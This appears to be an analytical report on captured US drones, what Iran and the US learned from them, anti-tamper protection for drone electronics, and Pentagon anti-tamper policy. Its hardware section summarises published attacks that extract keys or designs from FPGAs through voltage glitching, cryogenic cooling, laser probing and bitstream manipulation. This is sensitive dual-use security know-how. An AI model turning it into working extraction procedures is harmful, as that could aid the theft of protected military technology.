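Iran also has older American drones. In May, CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) confirmed that Iran had shot down an MQ-1, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. A photograph published with Binnie's *US Navy shoots down Iranian UAV approaching carrier* shows a recovered MQ-1 Predator in the Guards' permanent exhibition in Tehran. The photograph proves that Iran has the aircraft, but not what engineers did with it before it went on display.

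Ali Balali, an adviser to the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, says that Iranian experts are reverse-engineering the captured equipment. Iranian state television made this claim in Press TV's *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026). Six days later, Balali told Russian state media, in Sputnik's *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026), that Iran was adapting the designs to its own needs instead of simply reproducing them. The claim is plausible because Iran did much the same with the RQ-170. No product has appeared in public, but that is weak evidence against the claim, since the full-size copy of the RQ-170 took 29 months.

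The Reaper's design is a simpler explanation for its heavy losses than anything Iran learned from earlier wrecks. The US designed it to hunt insurgents who had no modern air defences, and it flies slowly and lacks stealth. According to Voice of Vienna's *Tehran Claims Catch of Seven US Drones Without Firing a Missile*, which relays an analysis by Iran's Tasnim news agency, several Iranian air-defence systems track their targets with optical sensors. These give off no radar signal that could warn the drone's crew. Iran could have built such a system without examining a Reaper.

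### The Dive-LD

The Dive-LD underwater drone, which Iran took near the Strait of Hormuz on 8 September 2026, is a better test of what a captor can learn because it was apparently intact. Sutton (2026), in *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model*, compared Iran's photograph of the partly submerged drone with pictures of the American model. He matched the flood holes, fastenings, small transparent mast and rudders arranged in an X, but could not tell what equipment the drone was carrying. Thanh Niên's *Iran nói 'bắt sống' UAV trinh sát, Mỹ bác bỏ* identifies it as a REMUS 600, but Sutton's match is more convincing because the REMUS 600 is much slimmer and torpedo-shaped.

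The two governments agree that Iran has the vehicle but disagree about its value. Iranian state media called it one of the "most modern" submarines of its kind. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, told NOTUS that it was a defective older model which had been surveying local waters (*U.S. Central Command Says American Drone Captured by Iran 'Malfunctioned'*). His account is in some tension with Anduril's marketing, which describes the Dive-LD as the most reliable large vehicle of its type, able to operate for up to ten days.

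Arab News' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who told Reuters that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems". He thought the software would be harder to get at because it has built-in defences. The article also quotes Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, who expects the capture to help Iran's Revolutionary Guards improve their own designs.

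Clark's distinction holds in practice. Engineers can measure a hull or take apart a pump or motor with ordinary tools, and no electronic protection will stop them. To copy the software, they must first extract it from the chips in readable form. Clark did not describe the defences, and nobody has published a test of them, so his doubt is an informed judgment about how hard the task is. Iran has not yet shown whether it can do it.

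Even the mechanical parts could be worth having. Iran already builds several kinds of underwater drone, and it has supplied at least two to the Houthis. Sutton considers the Dive-LD much more sophisticated than any of them. The Iranian weapons that other navies have intercepted on their way to Yemen are practical designs that Iran improved over time, so it could benefit from a better seal or a more efficient propeller without reproducing the whole American vehicle. Sutton adds that Iran might share the vehicle with Russia or China, whose laboratories may have a better chance with the software.

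It is unclear why the US did not retrieve the Dive-LD first. In 2022, when an Iranian ship tried to tow away a Saildrone, an American surface drone, the Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter to stop it. The Dive-LD had been inactive for more than a day, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is Dive-LD?* (2026). The Navy may have considered the vehicle unimportant, as it says, or lost track of it. It may also have judged a recovery too dangerous, because US forces had struck three Iranian oil tankers after attacks on Navy warships that weekend. Central Command's statement is consistent with any of these explanations.

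Iran's immediate gain was publicity. Its embassy in Ghana joked that the vehicle had arrived "fully intact" and was still blinking. The joke is poor evidence that the vehicle still had power, but if it did, that could matter technically, because some devices keep secrets in working memory only while switched on.

### The MQM-170 target drone

On 29 October 2026 the Guards' navy claimed to have taken over the controls of an American MQM-170 in the western part of the strait and landed it undamaged. Thanh Niên reports that Hawkins dismissed the claim as lies. A spokesman for the Guards later said that they had brought down seven, several almost intact. Naval Today's *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that on 16 November the navy announced its fourth capture of the type and said that the Guards had now captured eight drones intact in the area. La Nouvelle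 Tribune's *L'Iran affirme avoir capturé un quatrième drone américain MQM-170* (2026) notes that no independent evidence accompanied that announcement.

The MQM-170 is mainly a target for air-defence crews to practise shooting at, though it can also carry cameras. It is about 2.7 metres long, weighs roughly 68 kilograms and runs on a small piston engine. Captured intact, it would reveal little about advanced American technology. It would also be much more vulnerable to electronic attack than the RQ-170, since the US has little reason to protect a practice target's control link well. So even if Iran did take over several MQM-170s, that would not make its account of 2011 much more likely.

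Iran says it extracted data from the October drone showing that the aircraft took off from the coast of a country on the southern side of the Gulf, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Ormuz : l’Iran affirme avoir piraté un drone américain et l'avoir récupéré intact* (2026). Iran did not name the country. American forces have bases in several countries there, so anyone could have guessed this without the drone's data. A precise launch site and time would have been better evidence, because the US or the host country could have been asked to deny them.

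If the captures are real, Iran's main gain may be tactical. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone*, suggests that the MQM-170 could be useful for provoking Iran's air defences into revealing themselves while other American sensors listen. Tasnim's analysts make a similar suggestion. A crew that fires a missile at such a drone gives away its position and wastes an expensive weapon on a cheap target. Iran would avoid both by taking control of the drone electronically, even if it learned nothing from the airframe.

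### The US copies a Shahed

The clearest case of copied function is LUCAS, a US drone based on Iran's Shahed. According to the Wall Street Journal, the project began during the Biden administration, when a small Defense Department team set out to reverse-engineer a Shahed that had come down in Ukraine. Jacobs, in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*, relays former officials' claim that the US had last copied a foreign military design for its own use about fifty years earlier, when it copied a Soviet pontoon bridge.

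The Pentagon moved quickly, fielding a weapon about three years after the first wreck became available. Russia started firing Shahed-136s at Ukraine in the autumn of 2022, so the team cannot have had a specimen from there much earlier. The US deployed LUCAS to the Middle East in 2025 and first used it in combat in February 2026. Judging by Jacobs's account, much of those three years went into persuading people. The Pentagon had been spending nothing on drones of this kind, and some objected when it chose LUCAS, then still a mock-up, over more mature systems.

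A Shahed is easy to copy because its performance depends little on anything hidden. LUCAS has a composite airframe about three metres long, a small gasoline engine, a rear propeller and a warhead of 20 to 40 pounds. It flies at 63 miles an hour and has a range of 512 miles. Jacobs gives its price as $10,000 to $55,000, compared with at least $2 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. The government owns the design, so it could give the work to five manufacturers, each able to make about 300 a month.

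US officials say that LUCAS has hit weapons factories and air-defence sites, and that these strikes contributed to an 83 percent drop in Iranian drone attacks early in the war. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because American and Israeli aircraft were bombing Iran at the same time. But LUCAS clearly does the same job as a Shahed, flying a long way at low cost and exploding at its target. Iran has indirectly confirmed this by announcing that it has shot some down.

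LUCAS is not evidence that Iran could copy a Reaper as fast, because the US has far more industrial capacity and a Reaper depends on a satellite link and sensors that are much harder to reproduce than a lawnmower-sized engine. Iran did produce a full-size RQ-170 lookalike in less time than the US took to deploy LUCAS, but a true copy would have had to match the RQ-170's stealth and sensors, while LUCAS only had to match a simple function.

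Iran now claims to have captured LUCAS drones in turn. In March the Fars news agency published a video of a black delta-winged drone lying on the ground, described in Okezone's *Pamerkan Bangkai LUCAS, Iran Klaim Tembak Jatuh 131 Drone AS* (2026). The Guards said they had shot down two LUCAS drones on 23 March. The Zambian Observer's *IRGC Claims Recovery of U.S. LUCAS Drone Wreckage After Sea Crash* reports that the Guards also recovered parts from the sea, some in fairly good condition. In October the Iranian army said it had shot down another over the port of Bandar Abbas, and state media published a photograph of wreckage. The US had not confirmed that loss when DeCamp reported it in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026). The latest claim, in Press TV's *Iranian Army shoots down US LUCAS drone over Strait of Hormuz* (2026), dates from 23 November.

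Photographs are unusually weak evidence that Iran has captured a LUCAS, because it looks so much like the Shahed that Iran builds itself. But the US has used LUCAS in large numbers and some will have failed to explode, so Iran probably has pieces. Iran has little to learn from the airframe. It would be more interested in the parts the Americans added, such as the navigation, communications and any on-board AI, but it has not shown that it has extracted anything from them.

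### Which gains are well attested?

The table compares the cases. "Shown" means outsiders can see the gain or the other side's conduct confirms it. "Claimed" means only the captor says so. "None known" means there is no public evidence of a gain, though the captor may still have gained something.

| Captured drone | Condition | Shape | Function | Countermeasure | Data | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
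| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | Nearly intact | Shown | Copies fly; stealth and sensors doubtful | None known | Claimed; footage unverified | Shown |
| ScanEagle, Iran, 2012 | Apparently intact | Shown | Probable in part | None known | None known | Shown |
| RQ-4, Iran, 2019 | Torn pieces | None known | None known | None known | None known | Shown |
| MQ-9s, Yemen, 2023–2025 | From pieces to mostly whole | None known | None known | None known | None known | Shown |
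| MQ-9, Black Sea, 2023 | Sunk; small pieces recovered | None known | None known | None known | None known; US says it erased software | Little |
| MQ-9s, Iran, 2026 | Mostly pieces; one reportedly largely intact | Work claimed | Work claimed | None known | None known | Shown |
| Dive-LD, Iran, 2026 | Apparently whole | Likely, say analysts | Mechanical parts likely; software doubtful | None known | None known; US says it collected nothing sensitive | Shown |
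| MQM-170s, Iran, 2026 | Intact, says Iran; US rejects first claim | None known | None known | Electronic takeover claimed | Launch area claimed | Shown |
| LUCAS, Iran, 2026 | Wreckage, says Iran | Iran has the original | Iran has the original | None known | None known | Shown |
| Shahed-136, US, after 2022 | Recovered from Ukraine | Shown | Shown | Not the aim | None known | Little |

Propaganda and copied shape are the best attested gains. There is good evidence of copied function only for the Shahed-136, the simplest design on the list that anyone has tried to copy. Iran has claimed more than once to have extracted data, but it has never published anything that an outsider could check. There is almost no evidence that captors have gained countermeasures. The closest is an anonymous Iranian engineer's claim about learning from simpler American drones how to spoof GPS. No captor has publicly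 put a captured American drone back into service.

Copying shapes may not be what captors gain most from, because they have reason to hide other gains. Iran loses nothing by parading a flying wing, but announcing a way to detect the RQ-170 or jam the Reaper's data link would prompt the US to fix the weakness. Captors therefore have most reason to hide the gains that anti-tamper protection exists to prevent. The gains they display are mostly ones it could not have prevented, since protection inside a chip can't stop an adversary from measuring a wing.

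## How can a drone be protected from someone who already holds it?

Encryption keeps information scrambled until the owner needs it, but it can't hide the shape of a drone's wing or its radar-absorbing coating. The wing must have its real shape whenever the drone flies, and only the real coating material absorbs radar waves. At most, the manufacturer can keep some of the knowledge at the factory. A sample of the coating reveals its thickness and chemistry, but perhaps not how workers applied it evenly to a whole wing.

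Anti-tamper protection can do much more for the electronics, which hold software, chip designs, cryptographic keys and recorded data. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a report about AI chips, protective features can make tampering harder, detect it or respond to it. Huber and Scott suggest layering several techniques. An examiner works inward through the layers, from the case and circuit boards to the keys that unlock the software.

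### Coatings, enclosures and sensors

Manufacturers can cover a chip with a thin, opaque coating that chemicals cannot etch away. An examiner who removes it to see the circuits underneath is likely to wreck them. Such a coating weighs almost nothing, but a thick layer over a whole circuit board holds in heat and makes repairs difficult. Coatings have also caused some US systems to malfunction. A captor with several specimens can ruin a few while learning how to open the rest.

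He may also be able to avoid the coating. Near-infrared light passes through silicon, so a laser aimed at the back of a chip can reach transistors that a coating hides from the front. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment in which another team used this method to read data inside a chip just after the chip decrypted it. The equipment was expensive, but a government laboratory could afford it.

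An enclosure protects a whole board, including the wires between its chips. In a common design, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the board, and a circuit inside keeps measuring the mesh's electrical properties. If someone drills through the mesh, the measurements change and the circuit erases the keys. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, point out that a traditional mesh needs power from the time the device leaves a trusted factory until the end of its life, even though the device may run for only a fraction of that time. On a drone, that power comes from a battery that technicians must check and replace.

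The enclosure also adds weight, traps heat and gets in the way of repairs. Huber and Scott give the example of a depot technician who needs to lift a lid with a primed explosive beneath it. The drone's owner therefore needs a way to switch the protection off during maintenance, and a captor who discovers that method can use it too.

Radio waves could replace the mesh in larger or oddly shaped cases. A transmitter inside the case sends a signal, and a receiver records how it bounces off the contents. Any object that enters the case changes the pattern. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) tested this method by using a robot to push needles into two protected cases. The system detected needles less than a millimetre thick in a simple test enclosure and also detected probing of a running computer server during a ten-day trial.

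This technique would be harder to use in a drone than in a server room, because vibration and temperature changes also alter the pattern. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, list environmental noise among the weaknesses of the original approach, and note that an attacker could manipulate the radio signal. They made the technique more sensitive and robust by adding a surface inside the case that changes how the waves reflect, so the attacker has to deal with a pattern that the defender can keep changing.

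Some chips have built-in sensors that detect unusual temperatures, voltages or clock signals. The clock is the regular pulse that keeps a chip's circuits in step, and examiners often need to stop it to read the chip's contents. The US Office of Naval Research has asked industry for sensors that detect tampering without revealing that they have, according to Interference Technology's *Navy Seeks Anti-Tamper Technologies for Electronics Systems*. An examiner who does not know when he set off an alarm has trouble learning to avoid it on the next specimen.

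### The drone has to carry its own key

If an examiner gets through the enclosure and copies the drone's memory, encryption should make the copy useless. According to a 1997 estimate that Huber and Scott reproduce, trying every key would take 2 seconds for a 40-bit key, 35 hours for a 56-bit key and ten billion billion years for a 128-bit key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the estimate suggests that a captor will never guess a long enough one. Encryption also adds almost no weight.

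But a captor does not have to guess the key if it is inside the drone. The flight computer has to decrypt its software at start-up, and again if it restarts in the air. It cannot depend on its operators to send the key, because the data link may be down. So the drone has to carry either the key or the means to recreate it, and one of its chips has to hold the software in readable form while the drone is running. An encrypted AI model on a drone has the same weakness.

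Recorded imagery is easier to protect because the drone does not need to read it back. In public-key encryption, one key scrambles the data and a different key unscrambles it. A drone could carry only the first key while the second stays at its base. If the footage that Iran broadcast in 2013 did come from the RQ-170, either the recorder did not work this way or Iran found images elsewhere on board that had not yet been encrypted.

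Encryption also creates administrative work. If every drone in a fleet uses the same key, a captor who extracts it from one can read the software on all of them. Separate keys avoid this, but someone has to generate, load and keep track of a key for each aircraft, and the wrong key will stop a working drone from starting.

### Two studies of programmable chips

Many military systems use programmable chips called FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays). The buyer configures the chip's circuits by loading a design file, so anyone who can read the file can copy or study the design. Some FPGAs store the design internally and have no official way to read it out. Others load an encrypted file from a separate memory chip each time they start. Researchers have broken both kinds of protection.

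In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) tested the ProASIC3, a chip that stores its design internally and was widely used by military and industrial customers. Its manufacturer said that nobody could read the design back from a programmed chip, even with the optional security features switched off. The researchers sent undocumented commands to the chip's test port and measured the tiny changes in electrical activity that followed. They found a hidden function for reading the design and extracted the secret key that unlocks this function.

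They also got past every level of security on the chip. Extracting the main encryption key took seconds, and the stronger passkey took hours. The "permanent lock", which should have been the strongest protection, took minutes to break. The researchers used a different method to recover a complete design in a week from 50 specimens. No software update could remove the hidden function, because it was part of the silicon.

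Researchers disagree about whether this function was a "backdoor". Skorobogatov and Woods argue that someone put it there deliberately, while Ender and colleagues call it a bug that might be a backdoor. After an early draft of the study became public by accident, some blogs claimed it showed that Chinese manufacturers had planted backdoors. Skorobogatov (2012) dismisses this as rumour in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. The reason the function exists makes no difference to someone trying to extract a design from a captured drone.

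Eight years later, Ender and colleagues broke the encryption of Xilinx 7-Series chips, which load their design from outside. Ruhr University Bochum (2020) announced the flaw as Starbleed. The team made small changes to the encrypted file so that the chip decrypted it and left a fragment of the result where outsiders are allowed to read it. By repeating this, they recovered one complete design in 3 hours and 42 minutes without needing the key.

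The same flaw let them create altered designs that the chip accepted as genuine. They needed access to the port through which the chip receives its design, but no sophisticated equipment. Xilinx confirmed the problem within a day and said it could not be fixed without changing the silicon. Its newer chips were unaffected, but the 7-Series brought in about 35 percent of the company's revenue at the time, and equipment containing such chips can stay in service for decades. An intact enclosure around the board would have kept an attacker away from the port, which is a good reason to use several layers of protection.

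### Checking the software at start-up

Verified start-up protects against a captor who wants to change the software. The chip contains a small program that nobody can rewrite. When the drone starts, this program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the next, and so on until the whole system is running. Only the owner has the key that creates valid signatures, and it never has to leave the owner's premises, so the drone contains nothing that would let a captor forge one.

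The checks slow the start-up slightly and add almost no weight, but every repair or update has to carry a valid signature, and a mistake can ground the aircraft. Attackers look for anything the designers forgot to check. Ender and colleagues mention a newer Xilinx chip with a mode that encrypted the start-up software but did not check the instruction that specified where the processor should begin. Security researchers found that attackers could change this instruction to run their own code. The manufacturer had already advised customers to add other protections or use a different mode that checks signatures.

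Even a perfect check protects only the original computer. A captor who wants to fly the drone can replace that computer with his own. He would have to write new flight software, but the wings, engine and control surfaces would work as well as before.

### Where to keep the key

The simplest way to store a key is in tiny fuses that the manufacturer sets permanently inside the chip. They need no power or maintenance, but the key is still there when the drone reaches a laboratory, and a captor can switch the chip on and let it decrypt its software again. The alternative is a small battery-powered memory. A tamper sensor can erase this memory quickly, and the key also disappears when the battery runs down, so a neglected battery can disable the drone. An attacker may also be able to read the key without disturbing the memory's power supply. Ender and colleagues cite work in which researchers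 extracted such a key by heating parts of a chip with a laser and measuring small changes in current.

A third option is to recreate the key each time the drone starts instead of storing it. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and a circuit called a physical unclonable function, or PUF, measures the tiny differences and turns them into a number that serves as the key. When the power is off, there is no stored key for an examiner to find.

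The same idea can protect a whole board. Maringer and Hiller analyse a foil that wraps around the board and contains many crossing electrodes. The device derives its key from small variations in capacitance, the ability of neighbouring electrodes to hold charge. A hole in the foil changes these values, so the device computes the wrong key and cannot decrypt its secrets. Unlike a traditional mesh, the foil works without a battery, because the damage is still there when someone switches the device back on.

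But the foil also changes with temperature, humidity and age. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the device has to correct for these changes without correcting for damage from an attacker. Too little correction can lock the owner out on a cold morning, while a device that corrects too much may not detect a fine needle piercing the foil.

Maringer and Hiller report that designers want the foil to fail to produce the right key in fewer than one in a million attempts, or even one in a billion. In one practical scenario, they calculate that a foil needs at least 459 measuring points to be as secure as a 128-bit key. Each point takes up space and has to work for years. A repair that damages the foil also destroys the key, so technicians have to fit a new foil and encrypt the secrets again.

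The foil protects a drone that is switched off. Once the drone is running, the key is in working memory, and protecting the key requires faster sensors. Recreating a key may take seconds, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), while an active sensor can respond within about a thousandth of a second.

### Erasing the key in time

Zeroization means erasing keys or data so that what remains on the device is unreadable. A drone with encrypted storage only has to erase the key, which may be 32 bytes long, to make many gigabytes of files useless. This takes far less time and energy than overwriting the files. A harsher option, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes for AI chips, is to burn connections throughout the chip so that it never works again.

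Erasure can fail if the attacker stops the chip before it responds. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this to Xilinx FPGAs by suddenly lowering their supply voltage. The transistors stopped switching, so the sensors could not trigger an erasure, but the voltage was still high enough for the memory to keep its contents. The researchers then recovered secret data from the halted chips, in one case with a laser and in another by measuring how the chip reflected radio-frequency signals. The paper notes that the manufacturer also sells a security monitor, typically only to defence and aerospace customers, so the chips in a military drone may have protections that ordinary commercial ones lack.

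Later designs try to erase the data without waiting for the next clock pulse. In *Chypothermia*, Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026) tested whether extreme cold could disable the sensors themselves by cooling three chips from two manufacturers with liquid nitrogen. The clock circuits failed at about −100°C, −150°C and −176°C, and the built-in sensors stopped working properly, but the chips kept their data. One temperature sensor returned impossible readings without setting off its alarm.

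Cooling a chip this far takes time, and a working temperature alarm could detect it, so the team also tried combining moderate cold with a sudden voltage drop. They used this method on an FPGA version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, with a recent clock sensor added. The cold slowed the sensor enough for the voltage drop to halt the chip before it could erase its keys.

Dana and colleagues use a military drone to show why temperature alarms may not help. A drone may operate in the Arctic or in very cold air at high altitude, so an alarm that goes off at −40°C could erase the keys of a healthy aircraft. They assume designers will therefore often leave the alarm off or set it very low. As a countermeasure, they built a sensor that heats itself to stay at its normal working temperature, although this uses extra power.

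Both attacks are harder than Starbleed. The attacker needs specialised equipment, although Dana and colleagues say laboratories rent it out for a few hundred dollars an hour. The attacker also has to know where on the chip to look. The chip must be switched on with its secrets loaded, which it will not be if the drone has lost power and cannot recreate its key.

### The crew that had to use an axe

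On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a surveillance aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The EP-3E rolled almost upside down and fell thousands of feet before the pilot regained control and landed at a Chinese airfield on Hainan Island. CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* reports that on the way down, some of the 24 people on board threw classified material out of a hatch and smashed equipment with an axe. Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* says that China still gathered a large amount of material from the aircraft.

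A team from the Navy and the National Security Agency interviewed the crew, reenacted their attempts to destroy equipment, and examined the aircraft after China returned it. The Intercept published the team's leaked classified report as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017). The investigators concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, but they had minimal training and no standard way to destroy computers and storage media quickly. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) adds that the crew had never practised emergency destruction.

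The loss of the aircraft's encryption devices did much less damage than the loss of its interception equipment. The designers of the encryption devices had assumed that an enemy would one day obtain them, so their security depended on the keys, which normally changed every day. Within 15 hours of the landing, the US had replaced every key except a worldwide GPS key, and the investigators rated the damage to American encryption as low. The plan for the interception equipment was to destroy it before capture. This failed, and the investigators rated the damage to tactical interception as "medium", meaning that recovery would take a concerted effort. Both ratings assumed the worst case, and by July 2001 the US had seen no resulting change in Chinese communications.

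The investigators recommended protecting the information, for example by encrypting it, instead of relying on people to destroy equipment. This advice is even better for a drone, which has nobody on board to destroy anything. A computer can also erase an encryption key much faster than a crew can smash a hard drive. But the EP-3E's crew knew they were about to land in China, whereas a drone has to detect from its sensor data that an enemy is about to capture it.

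### One lost drone, step by step

Suppose a surveillance drone keeps its flight software encrypted in permanent memory. The key to the software is in battery-backed memory inside a wire mesh. Before takeoff, the crew load the radio keys into working memory, which needs power to keep its contents. The camera encrypts its recordings so that only the drone's base can read them.

1. **The link fails.** The drone flies in circles and waits. It erases nothing yet, because the link may come back and the crew would then need the radio keys to regain control.
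2. **The fuel runs low.** The drone cannot reach its base, so it descends. It could now erase the software key and keep flying, since a decrypted copy of the software is already running. But if the computer restarted on the way down, it would have no software and the drone would crash.
3. **The drone lands intact in hostile territory.** It has no link, it has stopped moving, and its computed position is far from any approved airfield. The computer takes these as signs of capture, erases the software key and the radio keys, and shuts itself down.
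4. **The power goes off.** Working memory loses its contents, usually within seconds, including the readable copy of the software. The small battery still powers the mesh.
5. **The captors open the case.** The mesh breaks and its circuit erases the battery-backed memory again, but there is nothing left in it to lose.

The captors still have the airframe, its coatings, the engine, the camera, the antennas and the chips. They can also keep the encrypted files in case someone finds a key later, and they can read anything the designers did not think to encrypt, such as a maintenance log in a commercial engine controller.

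The outcome is worse if the power fails on touchdown, before the computer has acted. The radio keys and the running software still disappear, but the software key survives because it has its own battery. Until that battery runs down or someone breaks the mesh, the captors can reconnect the main power, let the drone decrypt its software as usual and then try to freeze the chip while the software is loaded. If the key were stored in permanent fuses, they could take as long as they liked.

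False navigation signals could also prevent the erasure. In the Iranian engineer's account of 2011, the RQ-170 landed near Kashmar while its computer calculated that it was at its home base. A drone programmed to erase only when far from an approved airfield would erase nothing in that situation. The designers could drop this condition, but then a drone that lost its link and landed safely at home would erase its keys.

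### The cost of a false alarm

A false alarm is fairly harmless on the ground at a friendly base, where technicians can reload the keys. In the air, it could leave the drone unable to communicate with its operators or restart its flight computer. Over hostile territory, the protection could then cause the drone to crash or land where an enemy could recover it. If the response burned out the chip, technicians would have to replace it even after a safe landing.

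False alarms can easily outnumber captures. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would have ten false alarms a year if its sensors gave one in every 10,000 flight hours. If an enemy captured one drone a year in good condition, the protection would disable ten healthy aircraft for every captured one, and commanders might well ask for it to be turned off.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two signs of capture, such as a lost link and a landing, before the drone erases anything, but an enemy then only has to hide one of them. Designers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, for instance by having the drone erase old mission data as soon as something looks wrong and the software key only after landing. The US Army has looked for technology that tracks attempts to tamper with uncrewed systems and can deactivate battery-operated ones, according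 to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army researchers shop industry for technologies in miniature electronics, sensors, and anti-tamper*. A record of suspicious events would let operators decide what to do while they still have a link, but once the link is gone the drone has to respond automatically.

### Why engineers measure protection in time

Because these techniques mostly delay a captor, a program has to decide how much delay it needs. AcqNotes, a reference site for people who run US weapons programs, says a protection plan should state how long the anti-tamper measures are meant to delay exploitation and estimate how much time and money a redesign would take after a compromise. If a redesign takes three years and the protection holds for four, the US can field a new version before the captor learns how to defeat the old one.

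Such estimates are fragile because an attack is much quicker once someone knows how to do it. Ender and colleagues needed less than four hours to recover a design from a chip, but only after they had discovered the flaw and worked out how to use it. They would not have had to repeat that research for the next chip of that type, so one discovery can remove most of the delay for every drone that uses the same part, including those not yet captured.

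The number of captured drones also matters, because an examiner with only one intact drone may trip a sensor by mistake and erase the only key. Most of the Reapers that Iran shot down in 2026 were in pieces, but even a wrecked airframe may contain an undamaged circuit board. If those boards still have their keys, each one gives Iran's engineers another attempt to extract a key.

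## What does US policy require, and who decides?

Officials decide how many years of delay a drone's protection should provide, and US policy gives them wide discretion. The Pentagon expects every weapons program to check its design for critical program information (CPI). A program that finds CPI must protect it in proportion to the harm a compromise would do and the chance that an adversary will obtain the system. But no general rule requires anti-tamper protection on every drone that might come down in hostile territory.

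### From a memorandum to a directive

The Pentagon introduced the term "critical program information" in September 1997, according to *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022), a briefing by the official who directed its anti-tamper work. In February 1999 the under secretary responsible for acquisition issued a memorandum on using anti-tamper techniques in weapons programs, and a second memorandum followed in January 2001. That year the Air Force became executive agent for anti-tamper, which means it manages the work for the whole department. The anti-tamper office still counts from 2001, and DoD ATEA's *Announcing the 2026 DoD Anti-Tamper Conference* gives the theme of the April 2026 meeting as "25 Years of Anti-Tamper Resilience".

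A July 2008 instruction set out how programs should protect CPI. In May 2015 the Department of Defense replaced it with Instruction 5200.39, which contains the current definition of CPI. That September, the department issued Directive 5200.47E, which cancelled the 1999 and 2001 memoranda and confirmed the Secretary of the Air Force as executive agent.

Later revisions mostly changed which office is responsible for the directive. In 2018 the Department of Defense listed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment as the responsible official, and in December 2020 it moved the directive to the under secretary for research and engineering. The text still assigns duties to an older acquisition office that the department split up in 2018.

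The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection to Maintain Technological Advantage* (2020), better known as Instruction 5000.83, made anti-tamper protection part of weapon design engineers' work. It lists battlefield loss and exports as two ways advanced US technology can be exposed to reverse engineering.

None of these three documents changed in 2025 or the first eight months of 2026. In early September 2026, *DoW Instructions*, the Department of War's official list, showed that Instructions 5200.39 and 5000.83 were last changed in 2020 and 2021. The acquisition rules around them did change. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul that puts speed of delivery first, Executive Gov reported, and in April 2026 the department amended its general instruction on how programs buy weapons.

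The reforms have also left part of Instruction 5000.83 out of date. That part directs the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to make sure anti-tamper requirements enter the joint process for deciding what new weapons must do. The Pentagon ordered the end of that process in August 2025, and the instruction does not yet name a replacement.

Woods said in 2022 that the department was updating the anti-tamper directive to clarify who is responsible for protecting equipment that may leave US control. He also suggested a new term, "technology advantage elements", for critical technology on the weapon itself. *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023) instead proposed a single definition of CPI for the whole department. By August 2026 the department had still not published a revised directive.

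### "Cost-effective, risk-based" and "when warranted"

The directive's central sentence commits the Department of Defense to "cost-effective, risk-based protections, to include AT [anti-tamper] when warranted". The terms "cost-effective", "risk-based" and "when warranted" all make protection conditional.

"Risk-based" means that the level of protection depends on how serious a compromise would be and how exposed the system is to capture. The same software might need strong protection on a drone that flies over Iran but much less on a simulator that stays on a base in Nevada.

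"Cost-effective" means that the protection's benefits must justify the money spent, the added weight and the more difficult repairs. The directive contains no formula or threshold for judging this, so two competent officials could reach different conclusions about the same drone.

"When warranted" means that a program may rely on other kinds of protection. Instruction 5200.39 also allows alternatives. It lists anti-tamper among the protections that programs must use "at a minimum", but the list ends with "or equivalent countermeasures", so a program can argue that another measure is equivalent.

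There is a good case for this flexibility, because a rule that required anti-tamper protection everywhere would put tamper-detecting enclosures around equipment that no enemy is likely to touch. Woods's 2022 briefing records the defense industry's view that "unnecessary anti-tamper hurts the warfighter", because money spent on protecting old technology cannot buy new capability. Contractors have an interest in selling new capability, but the argument has merit. The drawback is that outsiders can rarely show that a program broke the rules by leaving a drone unprotected, because programs do not publish how they judged the risk.

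### The decision for one drone

In a hypothetical example, the Air Force is developing an unarmed reconnaissance drone with new software that finds camouflaged vehicles in images, a radar-absorbing coating that another program developed, and an ordinary commercial camera. The program manager is responsible for the drone's cost, schedule, performance and anti-tamper protection. The lead systems engineer writes the program protection plan, which covers all the ways the program will protect its technology.

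**Identifying CPI.** The engineers break the design into the smallest parts they can and look for anything that exceeds set thresholds for advanced or unique military capability. They also check a classified-program guide, ask experts and search a Pentagon database of CPI in other weapons. The camera is not CPI because it is an unmodified commercial product. The software is "organic" CPI, meaning this program created it, and the coating is "inherited" CPI from the earlier program.

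Anti-tamper protection applies only to what an adversary could find on the drone or on equipment that leaves US control with it. Woods gives the example of a programmable chip, whose design may be stored on the developer's computer, on the device that loads it onto the chip, and on the chip itself. Only the copy on the chip is a candidate for anti-tamper protection, so ordinary computer and building security has to protect the other copies.

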